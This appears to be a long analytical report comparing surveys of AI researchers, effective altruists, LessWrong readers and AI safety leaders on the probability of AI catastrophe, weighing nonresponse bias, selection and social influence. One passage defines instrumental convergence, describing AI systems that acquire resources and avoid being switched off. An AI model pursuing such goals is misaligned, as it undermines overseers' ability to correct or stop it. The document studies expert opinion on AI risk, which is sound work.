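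Grace and colleagues report that seniority also had little effect on the probability people gave to an extremely bad outcome. Long experience of AI research does not, by itself, seem to raise or lower people's estimates. If senior people in AI safety turn out to be more worried than beginners, the cause must be something particular to that field, such as how it selects people for jobs.

Respondents who said they had thought more about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave higher estimates on the extinction questions. The median was 9% among those who had thought about these effects "a lot" or "a great deal", and 5% among those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little". The survey described "a little" as the subject having come up in conversation a few times, and "a lot" as having thought enough to hold one's own views.

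Selection and influence explain this difference equally well. Researchers who find AI catastrophe plausible when they first hear about it will probably read more, and spending a year on the arguments may also make a researcher more worried. Grace and colleagues note that concerned people may think more about the subject, and say the result is hard to interpret.

Even if thinking about the subject caused the whole difference, a lot of thought would have raised the typical researcher's estimate by only 4 points, to 9%, well below the summit guests' 25%. Serious thought alone therefore does not seem to be enough to bring an ordinary machine learning researcher to the level common in Berkeley. However, someone who has thought "enough to have my own views" may still have spent far less time on the subject than a person who works on AI safety every day.

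The 2024 preprint also includes a much starker comparison, in which 71% of respondents who had thought more about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. This comparison is best ignored, because the same paper reports a median of 5% for that outcome in both groups. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must also be above 10%, so at least one of these results is wrong.

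### Who answered and who did not

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. Its size depends on why people did not reply, and with a response rate of 15% it could in principle be very large. On the question with five outcomes, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. The true share among all those invited would be about 9% if every nonrespondent would have given less than 5%, and about 94% if every nonrespondent would have given 5% or more.

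Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He complained that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and argued that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens it. If many sceptics declined for similar reasons, the respondents were more worried than the field as a whole. Even a representative sample would also give risk estimates that are too high if the questions themselves suggest danger.

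The organisers' links to AI safety may also have affected who replied. Five of the preprint's seven authors gave addresses in Berkeley and one in Oxford, while the other worked in Bonn. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, paid for the survey. The invitations named some of the authors and their institutions, so a researcher who followed AI safety could have recognised them and been keener to reply.

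Grace answered these objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She argued that few people could have stayed away because of the extinction questions, since the invitation did not mention them. Only about 15% of the people who opened the survey and looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer, and extinction appeared only on the third. About 95% of those who began reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

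These numbers limit how much people like Dietterich could have skewed the results. In the most extreme case, everyone who looked at the questions and left would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. Adding them back would reduce the share of researchers who gave it at least 5% from 58% to about 49%, and the median would fall to just under 5%.

People who never opened the survey are a larger source of uncertainty. Grace thinks AI safety specialists were probably more likely to take part, and reports that some wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, an answer nearly all AI safety specialists would presumably give. Grace also knows of a few researchers who refused to take part because of their views. A tiny informal poll suggested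 that such people might make up about 10% of those who did not reply, though she considers that share unlikely. Even at 10%, the median would stay at 5% if the other nonrespondents resembled those who answered.

The organisers also looked up 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average researcher, women 66%, those with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. Since researchers who studied in Asia gave higher risk estimates, this lower response rate should have made the overall result slightly too low. These differences are not very alarming, but public records don't show whether people who didn't respond had different views about extinction, and even professors with the same number of citations can disagree completely about it.

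Grace's best evidence comes from the respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, whose median was also 5%. Someone who remembers the topic coming up in conversation a few times at most is unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey out of fear of AI, or to have recognised the organisers' names. Committed worriers can't be the reason for the 5% median, because it doesn't change when they and everyone else with a moderate interest are excluded.

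Researchers who knew little about the subject might still have been more willing to reply if they felt vaguely uneasy about AI. If researchers who would give at least 5% were twice as likely to respond as the rest, the 58% among respondents would correspond to about 41% among everyone invited, and the true median would be below 5%.

Dietterich's complaint about framing is harder to answer for this group, because people who have never considered a question are probably the most easily swayed by how it is asked. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 5% because it feels like a small number. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme example from Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were far lower when the question included example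 odds of other rare events. Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers would react so strongly, partly because those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, but their evidence for this is the faulty comparison of 71% and 34%. The difference between 9% and 5% is in the same direction but is much weaker evidence.

The direction of the possible error matters more than its size for explaining how the networks came to be so worried. If the critics are right, the typical AI researcher puts the risk below 5%, and the gap between the networks and the rest of the field is wider than it looks. The objection is a serious problem for anyone who cites the survey to show that ordinary researchers fear extinction, but it doesn't explain the difference between those researchers and the people in Berkeley and Oxford.

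The comparison group has its own bias, which a higher response rate would not remove. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of experts may contain too many people who are optimistic about their field's potential. A student who expects AI to end in disaster has a reason not to build it, and may become a lawyer or an AI safety specialist instead. Some of the gap in concern between the networks and machine learning researchers could therefore exist because concerned people avoid the profession.

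### Other surveys of researchers

Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team reports that the existential threat was not the main worry for most respondents. This seems at first to contradict the smaller AI Impacts survey.

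The two surveys are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something far more likely. AI Impacts found much the same when it asked 1,345 of its 2023 respondents to rate eleven possible problems. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share who said it deserved extreme concern. The UCL result is evidence of what researchers worry about, but it can't be converted into a probability and compared with the networks' estimates.

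The UCL survey's size does not make it more reliable. According to Grace, its response rate was 4%, the team did not clearly explain how it chose whom to invite, and it apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Grace is judging a rival survey, but the difference between its 4% response rate and the 15% for Grace's own survey is real, and the worries about nonresponse apply to the UCL survey at least as strongly.

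Two older surveys asked questions closer to AI Impacts' own. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, and 524 of the 2,652 they invited took part. The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, with human extinction again as the example, was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' surveys before and after it. The response rate of 20% was somewhat higher than in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which might suggest that surveys find less worry when a larger share of the people invited respond. But AI Impacts' 2016 survey also had a higher response rate than its 2023 one, and the two had the same median.

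The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 covered people who published at conferences on computational linguistics, the branch of AI concerned with human language. Julian Michael and colleagues asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of 327 respondents, about 5% of the target population of 6,323, 36% agreed. Respondents could agree that such a catastrophe was plausible without thinking it likely. Most of them answered before ChatGPT made their field famous, and later researchers in the field may well think differently.

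Much of the disagreement may come from differences in what people have read. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 78% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

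Instrumental convergence is a term from the networks' own literature, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped to make it known, so having heard of it is partly a sign of contact with the networks or their books. Field's result therefore links contact with concern, but doesn't by itself show that sceptics are unaware of the arguments, as an AI safety specialist might conclude. People may become worried because they meet the argument, or look for the argument because they are worried. Others may know it well and reject it, although there can't be many of them in this sample, where 21% is only about 23 people. Experiments that measure people's views before and after they hear such arguments can do more to separate these possibilities.

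In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues suggest that the respondents had the general public in mind. Even so, it is striking that a field with a median risk estimate of 5% is so dismissive of other people's fears.

Concern among researchers may have grown since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, and a preference for slowing down is not a risk estimate.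 But if the whole field is becoming more worried, some of the increase in concern among network members would have happened without the networks.

### No estimates by city or institution

Nobody appears to have published researchers' risk estimates by city or by named institution. The smallest area in AI Impacts' 2023 breakdowns is a world region, so "North America" combines Berkeley with Toronto and Texas. Its other breakdown, by academia and industry, groups researchers at the leading AI companies with those at all other companies.

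Small samples are part of the difficulty. AI Impacts divided its 2,778 respondents among three versions of the extinction question, so no version had more than 1,321 answers worldwide. Very few of those would come from any one university, and publishing them by university might reveal how individuals answered.

The most useful people to survey would be machine learning researchers in Berkeley and Oxford who have no ties to effective altruism or the rationalist community. If they put the risk at about 5%, like researchers elsewhere, living near the networks would make little difference, and the explanation would have to involve membership. If they put it at 15%, they might have picked up their neighbours' views, or the two universities might attract people who were already worried.

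## Surveys of effective altruists, LessWrong readers and AI safety leaders

No survey of AI researchers reports risk estimates by city, but the EA Survey's organisers have compared effective altruists in the Bay Area, Oxford and other places. This online questionnaire about the movement has run every year or two since 2014. The non-profit Rethink Charity ran the early rounds, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities has analysed the later ones. Respondents say how much they prioritise AI risk, not how likely they think a catastrophe is, so the results are only indirect evidence about risk estimates.

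### What a priority rating measures

Respondents rate each cause on a five-point scale from deserving none of the movement's resources to being the top priority. Their ratings depend on both how large they think the danger is and how much good they think the money would do.

Suppose Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and thinks a large research programme would remove a tenth of that risk. Ben puts the chance at 30% but thinks the same programme would remove only 1/300 of it. Ana expects the programme to lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, and Ben expects 0.1. Ana therefore has twice as much reason to fund it, although her risk estimate is one-fifteenth of Ben's.

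Values also affect how people rate AI risk. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey* analysed the 2022 round, which about 3,000 people answered. Respondents tended to rate AI risk higher if they thought effects on the very long-term future matter most, or if they were comfortable (as 66% were) backing projects with a low chance of a very large benefit. These views were much less closely related to how people rated biosecurity or nuclear security. Someone who holds both views might put AI first even if they estimate the risk at only 1%.

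People can also think a catastrophe is fairly likely without wanting the field to give more to preventing AI takeover. Before CEA's 2026 Summit on Existential Security, guests rated whether the field should give less or more to various problems, on a scale from −2 to +2. On average, they slightly favoured giving less to takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14), though they also gave a median of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century. They were much keener to spend more on preventing people from using AI to seize power (+0.78). Presumably many thought that misaligned AI already gets a large share of the field's attention.

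### The Bay Area and Oxford

The clearest geographical comparison comes from the 2017 survey, in which 62.7% of Bay Area respondents rated AI as a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6% elsewhere, according to Eve McCormick's write-up. The Bay Area had 3.7% of all respondents but 9.6% of those who rated AI the top priority. Since about 16% of the whole sample gave AI that rating, these figures imply that roughly 42% of Bay Area respondents did, compared with 15% of everyone else. The gap between the Bay Area and other places was therefore wider for rating AI the top priority than for rating it a top or near-top priority.

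These percentages come from a small group, probably 50 to 70 people in the Bay Area. McCormick gives a p-value of 0.01 for the first comparison, meaning that if the two populations did not differ, about one random sample in a hundred would show a gap this large. One reader objected that this calculation means little for a sample that is far from random. The organisers had recruited respondents through charities, local groups and Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists. If an unusually large share of the Bay Area's respondents came from the blog, the survey would exaggerate how far effective altruists there differed from those elsewhere.

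McCormick reports that in every place with more than ten respondents except the Bay Area, the most popular causes were global poverty and research into which causes to prioritise. McCormick also writes that environmentalism ranked second in Oxford and Cambridge, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. On either account, AI was not among Oxford's two most popular causes, which is surprising because Bostrom had written *Superintelligence* there a few years earlier.

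AI could have missed the top two in Oxford because the survey listed it separately from other risks to the far future, and people there divided their support among them. In the whole sample, 237 people made AI their top priority and 150 chose the other far-future risks, while 601 chose poverty, a single category covering health, education and economic aid. However, the *EA Survey 2018 Series* found that the following year, British respondents gave AI risk less support, and global poverty more, than those in the other main countries.

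The claim that high estimates cluster in Oxford is more plausible for a few institutions than for the city's effective altruists as a whole. FHI was a small research group, and Oxford was also home to Giving What We Can, whose members had mostly joined to fight poverty. In 2017, someone could live among Oxford's effective altruists and rarely meet anyone whose top priority was AI.

The Bay Area did not account for much of the movement's interest in AI either. More than 90% of the respondents who put AI first in 2017 lived elsewhere, and leaving out the Bay Area would have lowered the share of the sample who put AI first by only about 1 percentage point. In the 2019 survey, the Bay Area, London, Oxford and Cambridge together had 19.5% of the respondents who named a city. Rethink Priorities reported that the Bay Area was still the most common location in 2020, with 6.3% of respondents, just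 ahead of London with 5.6%. Most effective altruists who prioritise AI must have come to that view without living in Berkeley, though they may well have read what people there wrote.

The 2017 gap is probably larger than the effect of living in the Bay Area. MIRI, several other AI safety organisations and the big AI companies are there, which gave people who already wanted to work on AI a good reason to move that people who wanted to work on malaria didn't have.

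### Engagement and membership

People's involvement in effective altruism predicts their priorities better than where they live does. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* found that more involved groups generally gave higher priority to AI and the long-term future, and lower priority to global poverty and climate change. Every later round has shown much the same pattern.

Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* tried to separate the influences of different memberships and characteristics by comparing people who differed in one, such as belonging to LessWrong, while statistically holding the others it measured constant. LessWrong members had 2.5 times the odds of similar non-members of giving AI risk the top rating (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.4). If a non-member had a 20% chance of giving that rating, a similar member would have about a 38% chance. People who had come into the movement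 through the careers charity 80,000 Hours also rated AI higher, with odds 1.9 times those of others.

When respondents had to choose a single broad cause, LessWrong members were 19.8 percentage points more likely than similar non-members to choose the long-term future, which included reducing existential risks. The confidence interval was 13 to 27 points, so there is little doubt that members differed from other respondents. But diet was a much stronger predictor of concern for animals. The odds that vegetarians and vegans would give animal welfare a high rating were 7 times those of meat eaters. Giving up meat probably did not cause all of that difference, since concern for animals is a common reason to give it up. Concern about AI is likewise a reason to join LessWrong.

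The models, which included respondents' memberships, politics, gender, diet and route into the movement, explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in ratings of the various causes, and about 15% of the variation in the choice of a single broad cause. These factors were therefore poor predictors of how someone would rate AI. If groups such as LessWrong exerted strong pressure to conform, one might expect membership to predict opinion better. However, "member" covers both occasional readers of a website and people who share a house with its regular writers, so a group could change its core members a great deal without much effect on the average across all members.

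Rethink Charity warned readers not to overinterpret the associations, which it thought the models probably overestimated. Many of the memberships overlap, so it is hard to tell which one matters. Support for the long-term future also did not rise steadily with engagement in the movement. People who reported no engagement were more favourable to it than those with mild or moderate engagement, even though they gave AI risk one of its lowest average ratings.

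By 2022 the most involved respondents clearly favoured causes concerned with the long-term future, which the movement calls longtermist. Elsey and Moss used respondents' ratings of their own involvement to divide them into a more engaged and a less engaged group of about equal size. They then looked at which causes each person rated highest.

| Highest rating went to | More engaged | Less engaged |
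|---|---|---|
| Only longtermist causes | 47% | 26% |
| Only causes that help people soon | 13% | 31% |

The remaining respondents either gave both kinds of cause the same top rating or rated something else highest, such as animal welfare. Longtermist causes included pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, but the more engaged respondents rated AI risk above every other cause on average. Americans rated longtermist causes slightly lower than people elsewhere did, when the analysts controlled for engagement, age and other characteristics.

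High engagement was again the strongest predictor of people's priorities in 2024, when about 1,850 people rated the causes. The more engaged respondents wanted 38.9% of the movement's resources to go to longtermist work, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged. The analysts dropped country of residence from their models after finding that a few unusual countries, such as the Philippines and India, had produced an apparent effect of location on ratings of AI risk. The effect had appeared when they compared the United States with all other countries, but separate estimates for each country showed that the United States was close to most of the others.

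This doesn't rule out a Bay Area effect, because a national average combines Berkeley with the rest of the United States, where most American effective altruists live. It does count against the idea that priorities reflect a general American attitude to technology. Some regional differences may also be due to how involved respondents were. In 2019, Rethink Priorities found that respondents outside the United States and Europe gave climate change a higher priority, and those regions also had the largest shares of barely engaged respondents.

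Influence is an obvious explanation for the link with engagement, because people who go to more events and read more of the movement's writing encounter more arguments about AI. In 2022, more engaged respondents were also more likely to agree that they had learned a lot from effective altruists with different priorities. But priorities may also affect engagement. Effective altruism offers many jobs, grants and conferences to someone who prioritises AI, while someone who prioritises climate change will find most of these elsewhere and may therefore report being less involved. People who dislike the movement's growing attention to AI may also participate less or stop answering the survey.

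A smaller survey in the winter of 2023–24 covered the first of these processes, the choice to join. It asked respondents whether they would still have become involved if the movement had done little on the causes that most interested them at the time. About 57% thought it at least probable that they would have, while 31.5% thought it more likely that they would not. Most also said that the movement's general ideas had mattered more to them than its specific causes. People may not know what they would have done, and the figures cover every cause, not only AI safety. If the figures are roughly right, a large minority of members joined partly because of the causes the movement promoted, and many others arrived with interests that could later change.

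In the 2024 survey, people who prioritised AI were more likely to reject the idea that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. They probably did not adopt their view on AI out of deference to those experts. They may have reached it independently or deferred to authorities inside the movement, and the survey question does not distinguish between the two.

Support for AI as a cause has grown. The share of respondents who wanted no resources to go to it fell from about 16% in the 2014 and 2015 surveys to about 6% in 2017, and the share who gave it the top rating rose from about 16% in 2017 to 35% in 2024. Different people answered each time, and the number who rated causes fell from about 3,000 in 2022 to about 1,850 in 2024, so recruitment and departures could have produced much of the rise.

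### LessWrong readers

Volunteers have run a LessWrong census in most years since 2009. Unlike the EA Survey, it includes probability questions. The organiser also encourages people who don't quite see themselves as rationalists to respond, because they make a "fantastic active control group" (*2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, 2025).

In the 2024 census, the median respondent put the probability of a global catastrophe at 30%. The middle half of the 236 answers ran from 10% to about 65%, and the mean was 38.7%. The question also covered causes other than AI, so a typical reader's estimate for an equally severe catastrophe caused by AI should be lower.

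The 2023 census reported a median of 65% under nearly the same heading, but that question probably asked for the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, in which case the median corresponds to a risk of about 35%. The organiser labelled the 2024 version of the question "fixed", its results look roughly like the 2023 results subtracted from 100%, and readers are unlikely to have become so much less worried in a year.

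Most of these respondents had little in-person contact with the rationalist community. In 2024, 65% had never been to a LessWrong meetup, and 16% went regularly. In 2023, 82.5% had never visited the in-person community in California, while about 6% had been part of it for years. High estimates of catastrophe are therefore common among people who know the community mainly online. Socializing in Berkeley can't have directly persuaded most of them, though years of reading LessWrong could have.

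How readers found LessWrong fits both selection and influence. In 2024, the largest group, 22%, had come through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very long fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry Potter. Another 17% had followed a link from Slate Star Codex or its successor, and 13% had heard of the site from a friend. Readers who came through the fan fiction were probably not looking for people who fear AI, which fits influence. But people who enjoy a very long story about a boy who reasons his way to unpopular conclusions may already have been inclined to accept a strange argument about AI, which fits selection.

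The published summaries do not compare estimates of catastrophe by respondents' location or meetup attendance, although the organiser made similar comparisons for other questions. For example, he found that people who had attended rationality workshops were more confident about the techniques taught there. A reader asked whether the workshops had increased people's confidence or attracted those who were already confident. The organiser agreed that he could not tell and added a warning to the results.

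Many of the individual answers are public, so it would be easy to compare the catastrophe estimates of respondents who regularly attend meetups with those of respondents who never do, but the comparison would not be very precise. In 2024, 44 respondents attended regularly and 175 never did. Estimates varied so much that the averages of the two groups would have to differ by about 10 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A smaller effect of meeting other rationalists in person could easily go unnoticed.

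The census also misses most readers. It had 3,083 respondents in 2016 but only 279 in 2024, partly because, according to the organiser, he promoted it less. More than a quarter of the 2024 respondents had written a post featured on the site's front page, which he saw as an obvious sign that the survey attracts unusually committed users. If commitment and concern go together on LessWrong as they do in effective altruism, the typical reader's estimate is lower than the census suggests.

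### AI safety leaders

AI safety specialists gave high estimates well before ChatGPT made their concerns widely known. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. They worked at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four (about 38%) replied.

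Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20% (mean about 30%) for humanity not doing enough technical research on AI safety, and 30% (mean about 40%) for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

These are not quite risk estimates because, as one respondent pointed out, a future can be far better than the present and still fall drastically short of the best one possible. Another respondent, who answered 50% to the second question, said a narrower reading would have reduced the answer to about 15%. Bensinger also set no time limit. For these reasons, comparing his 30% with the 25% from the 2026 summit does not show that AI safety specialists have become calmer.

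The replies differed between organisations. One reader noted that MIRI staff gave much higher figures than other respondents. At FHI in Oxford, at least five people answered both questions with about 10% or 15%. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is in Berkeley, as MIRI is, yet one of its researchers gave the same 10% and 15% as someone at FHI. With so few people this is only suggestive, but employer seems to have mattered more than city. MIRI could have hired people who were already unusually worried, or working there could have made them so.

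In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five of these organisations would put the chance of a permanent, drastic loss caused by unsolved technical problems above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations who replied to his survey did so on the first question, which was closer in meaning to his prediction. He suggested that views had changed since 2017 and that he should have been less sure of his prediction. If a long-standing insider could overestimate how worried his colleagues were, newcomers could do the same, and might then feel pressure to agree with a consensus that does not exist.

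Social pressure can also push estimates down. In the discussion of Bensinger's results, a reader asked why they were higher than most of the roughly 15 estimates that people in the field had already made public. Another replied that people might avoid giving high numbers in public for fear of seeming weird. This commenter had felt uneasy about answering honestly even in an earlier survey of AI safety researchers, worrying that high figures would make the community look odd. The commenter had also noticed giving lower odds than usual of powerful AI arriving soon when talking to people who might find high odds off-putting. The pressure on people in AI safety circles may therefore depend on whether they are talking to colleagues or outsiders.

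### The 2026 summit

The leaders who came to the Summit on Existential Security in 2026 disagreed about the size of the risk almost as much as Bensinger's respondents had. The survey took place in February, before the event, and 59 people let the organisers publish their answers. The median estimate was 25%, but a minority of very high answers, including nine of 70% or more, raised the mean to 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. People who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in the estimates.

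The question about extinction or disempowerment did not name AI as the cause. Most of the guests' comments were about AI, but one guest said most of their estimate came from other effects of advancing technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The median for AI alone would probably be somewhat below 25%, so the gap between these leaders and the 5% median among AI researchers is probably a little smaller than it looks.

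Critics in the comments made two complaints, the first about who had attended. The commenter who described the guests as sharing "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" views estimated that this cluster does only about 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms and doubt that human-level AI is near often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend an event on "existential security". But one attendee thought that about two and a half of the five groups critics had named as missing were decently represented.

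The second complaint was that the organisers had shaped the answers, creating what the critic called an echo chamber. Before the summit, participants circulated memos about what the field should do. The organisers put some of these on a reading list, including several in which prominent people urged more work on the danger of humans using AI to seize power. Participants then answered a survey about priorities, and the published results presented their answers as the views of leaders in the field.

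The organisers accepted the point about selection but thought the critic exaggerated the effect of the memos. They had highlighted some memos at first but soon began ordering them by guests' votes, and some of the highlighted ones did poorly. Disagreements within the field were part of the reason for the survey, and many guests would have considered the questions beforehand. The organisers also thought many guests had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though they lacked complete data on this.

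The complaint about the memos applies mainly to the questions about priorities, because those memos argued about which danger deserved more attention. A few days of reading them seems unlikely to move an experienced researcher's estimate of extinction or disempowerment from 5% to 25%. The organisers could test for a smaller effect by comparing people who answered early with those who answered late. The complaint about invitations is more serious, because it applies to every result and the organisers largely accept it.

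The pattern of answers also looks more like selection than pressure to agree. Guests' estimates varied enormously, but nobody gave less than 5%, so the least worried person in the published results was about as worried as the median AI researcher. If guests had been copying each other's numbers, their answers would probably have clustered. A group that admits anyone who takes the danger seriously, and lets them disagree about its size, would produce a wide spread with few low answers. But a community could also produce this pattern by persuading its sceptics that the risk is substantial without persuading them of any particular figure.

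The selection would not have to be very strict to produce the summit's median of 25%, because many ordinary AI researchers also have high estimates. Judging by AI Impacts' 2023 question about losing control of AI, inviting only the more worried half of respondents would be enough. Judging by the question with five outcomes, the invitations would have to be limited to the most worried fifth.

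## Surveys that follow the same people over time

Selection alone could have produced a group as worried as the summit's guests, but if it did, most members should still hold roughly the views they arrived with. Surveying the same members twice can test this. Hurford and Barnett (2017) matched 184 people's answers across the 2015 and 2017 EA Surveys, in what appears to be the only published panel of effective altruists that covers AI. Respondents could leave an email address, which the organisers stored in scrambled form so that answers could be matched anonymously.

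### What changed between 2015 and 2017

Hurford and Barnett looked at who had started or stopped rating each cause as a top or near-top priority. Thirty-six people (19.6%) gave AI that rating in 2017 but not in 2015, and seven (3.8%) did the reverse. The net gain was 29 people, or about 16% of the panel. The percentages they published for AI and global poverty convert into these numbers of people:

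| | Moved up | Moved down | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a top or near-top priority | 36 | 7 | +29 |
| Poverty as a top or near-top priority | 9 | 17 | −8 |
| AI as the top priority | 24 | 13 | +11 |
| Poverty as the top priority | 11 | 35 | −24 |

Politics lost 13 people on the broader measure, and risks to the far future other than AI gained 14.

The shift towards AI is too lopsided to be due to chance. If members were equally likely to move towards AI or away from it, a split at least as uneven as 36 to 7 would occur in about one panel in 100,000. Careless answers don't explain the shift either, since they should move about as many people down as up. The result for the broader measure of poverty is much less clear, because a split at least as uneven as 17 to 9 would occur by chance about one time in six.

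Few people stopped prioritizing poverty altogether. Many no longer ranked it first but still rated it highly, while AI moved near the top of their lists too. Only 24 people newly ranked AI first, so at least 11 of the 35 who stopped ranking poverty first did not replace it with AI.

Some of these changes in cause priority may have had little to do with fear of AI. Other far-future risks also gained supporters, which suggests that some members had come to care more about distant generations. That would raise their rating of AI as a cause even if their estimate of its risk stayed the same. But AI gained about twice as many people, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

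The panel also gives a rough estimate of how many supporters of AI work were recent converts. Hurford and Barnett report that about half of the people who had discovered effective altruism by 2013 rated AI a top or near-top priority in 2017. If the same share of the panel did, that would be about 92 people. Thirty-six of them had adopted that view since 2015, so the other 56 already held it. On that assumption, support within the panel rose from about 34% to 50% in two years. A change that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that members' priorities are fixed when they join.

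### Why the change may not be influence

Hurford and Barnett had no comparison group of outsiders, so we can't tell how much of the change would have happened anyway. AI was advancing quickly at the time. In March 2016, between the two surveys, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, at the board game Go, and the match made headlines around the world. People with no connection to effective altruism might also have decided that year that AI deserved more attention.

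The closest outside comparison is AI Impacts' surveys of machine learning researchers. The share who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from about half in 2016 to more than two-thirds in 2022. The questions and dates differ too much from the panel's to subtract one change from the other. But support for AI safety clearly grew outside the movement too, so some of the panel's 16-point rise probably reflects a wider trend.

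Everyone in the panel had also joined before the first survey. If people change their minds most in their first few months, when the arguments are new to them, much of the movement's influence would have happened by 2015. The panel would then understate the effect of joining, though it might overstate the effect of staying two more years. Comparing recent arrivals with long-standing members in the panel would help, but Hurford and Barnett published no such breakdown, and one based on 184 people would not have been very precise.

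### The people who did not answer twice

The 184 were a small minority of those who could have been in the panel. The survey's organisers later found that only 16% of the effective altruists who gave an email address in 2015 appeared in the 2017 survey under the same address. That implies an original group of about 1,150, of whom roughly 970 are missing from the panel.

The published data are consistent with either a 16-point gain or no net change, depending on what happened among the 970 missing people. If they changed in the same way as the 184, the true gain would be 16 points. But if those who cooled on AI outnumbered those who warmed to it by just 3 in every 100 of the 970, that would cancel out the 29-person gain, and the original group would show no net change.

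Many of the people missing from the second survey were probably still in the movement. Some may have changed their email address or ignored the survey. McGeoch and Hurford (2017) also mention that the organisers offered a shorter "Donations Only" version that year to people who had taken earlier surveys. Members who chose it presumably did not rate the causes again, so the panel may have lost some loyal members as well as people who had drifted away.

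Even so, selective exit can't explain the 36 people who moved towards AI, because each of them changed their answer over two years. It could only have hidden people who moved the other way. The panel is therefore much better evidence that some members changed their minds than of how the typical member changed.

### Veterans and newcomers

Hurford and Barnett also looked at everyone who answered in 2017, a much larger sample. They compared "veterans", who had learned about effective altruism by 2013, with people who had discovered it since. Veterans were more likely to rate AI a top or near-top priority and less likely to rate poverty that highly. The difference was in the same direction whichever year from 2011 to 2015 they used as the dividing line.

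This fits what many effective altruists say about their movement, that people join through an interest in poverty and come to care about AI after hearing more of the arguments. But the veterans may have been different from the start. People who joined before effective altruism became better known in 2014 were perhaps more likely to come from a small circle that already discussed AI. Veterans with little interest in AI may also have left by 2017.

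The answers about poverty show how misleading comparisons between newcomers and veterans can be. Newcomers were less keen than veterans on poverty as a cause in the 2015 survey, but keener in 2017. If time in the movement steadily turned people away from that cause, newcomers should have been keener both times. Hurford and Barnett warned that people who joined in different years may have had different attitudes, and that the data did not clearly show whether members turned away from the cause over time.

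They were less cautious about AI. They thought the panel and the cohort comparison together suggested that more exposure to the movement makes people more likely to support AI safety. The two results point the same way, and the panel shows that some people changed their minds. But their warning about poverty applies equally to AI. Their animal welfare results add to the doubt, because people in the panel moved towards that cause even though veterans and newcomers supported it at about the same rate. Comparing cohorts can evidently miss a real change of mind, as well as suggest one that never happened.

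Later surveys weaken the idea that people give AI more priority the longer they stay. In the 2022 *EA Survey*, more recent joiners gave higher ratings to most causes, including longtermist causes, the group that includes AI, after analysts controlled for engagement, age and other characteristics. Recent joiners may have been more generous with their ratings. But if length of membership itself had much effect, one would expect longer-standing members to rate longtermist causes higher.

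In the 2020 survey, engagement predicted priorities better than length of membership did. More engaged respondents were more longtermist even among people who had joined in the same year, while priorities differed fairly little between early and late joiners who were equally engaged. So any influence probably depends more on how involved people are than on how long they have belonged. The same result could arise if longtermists become more involved because the movement suits them.

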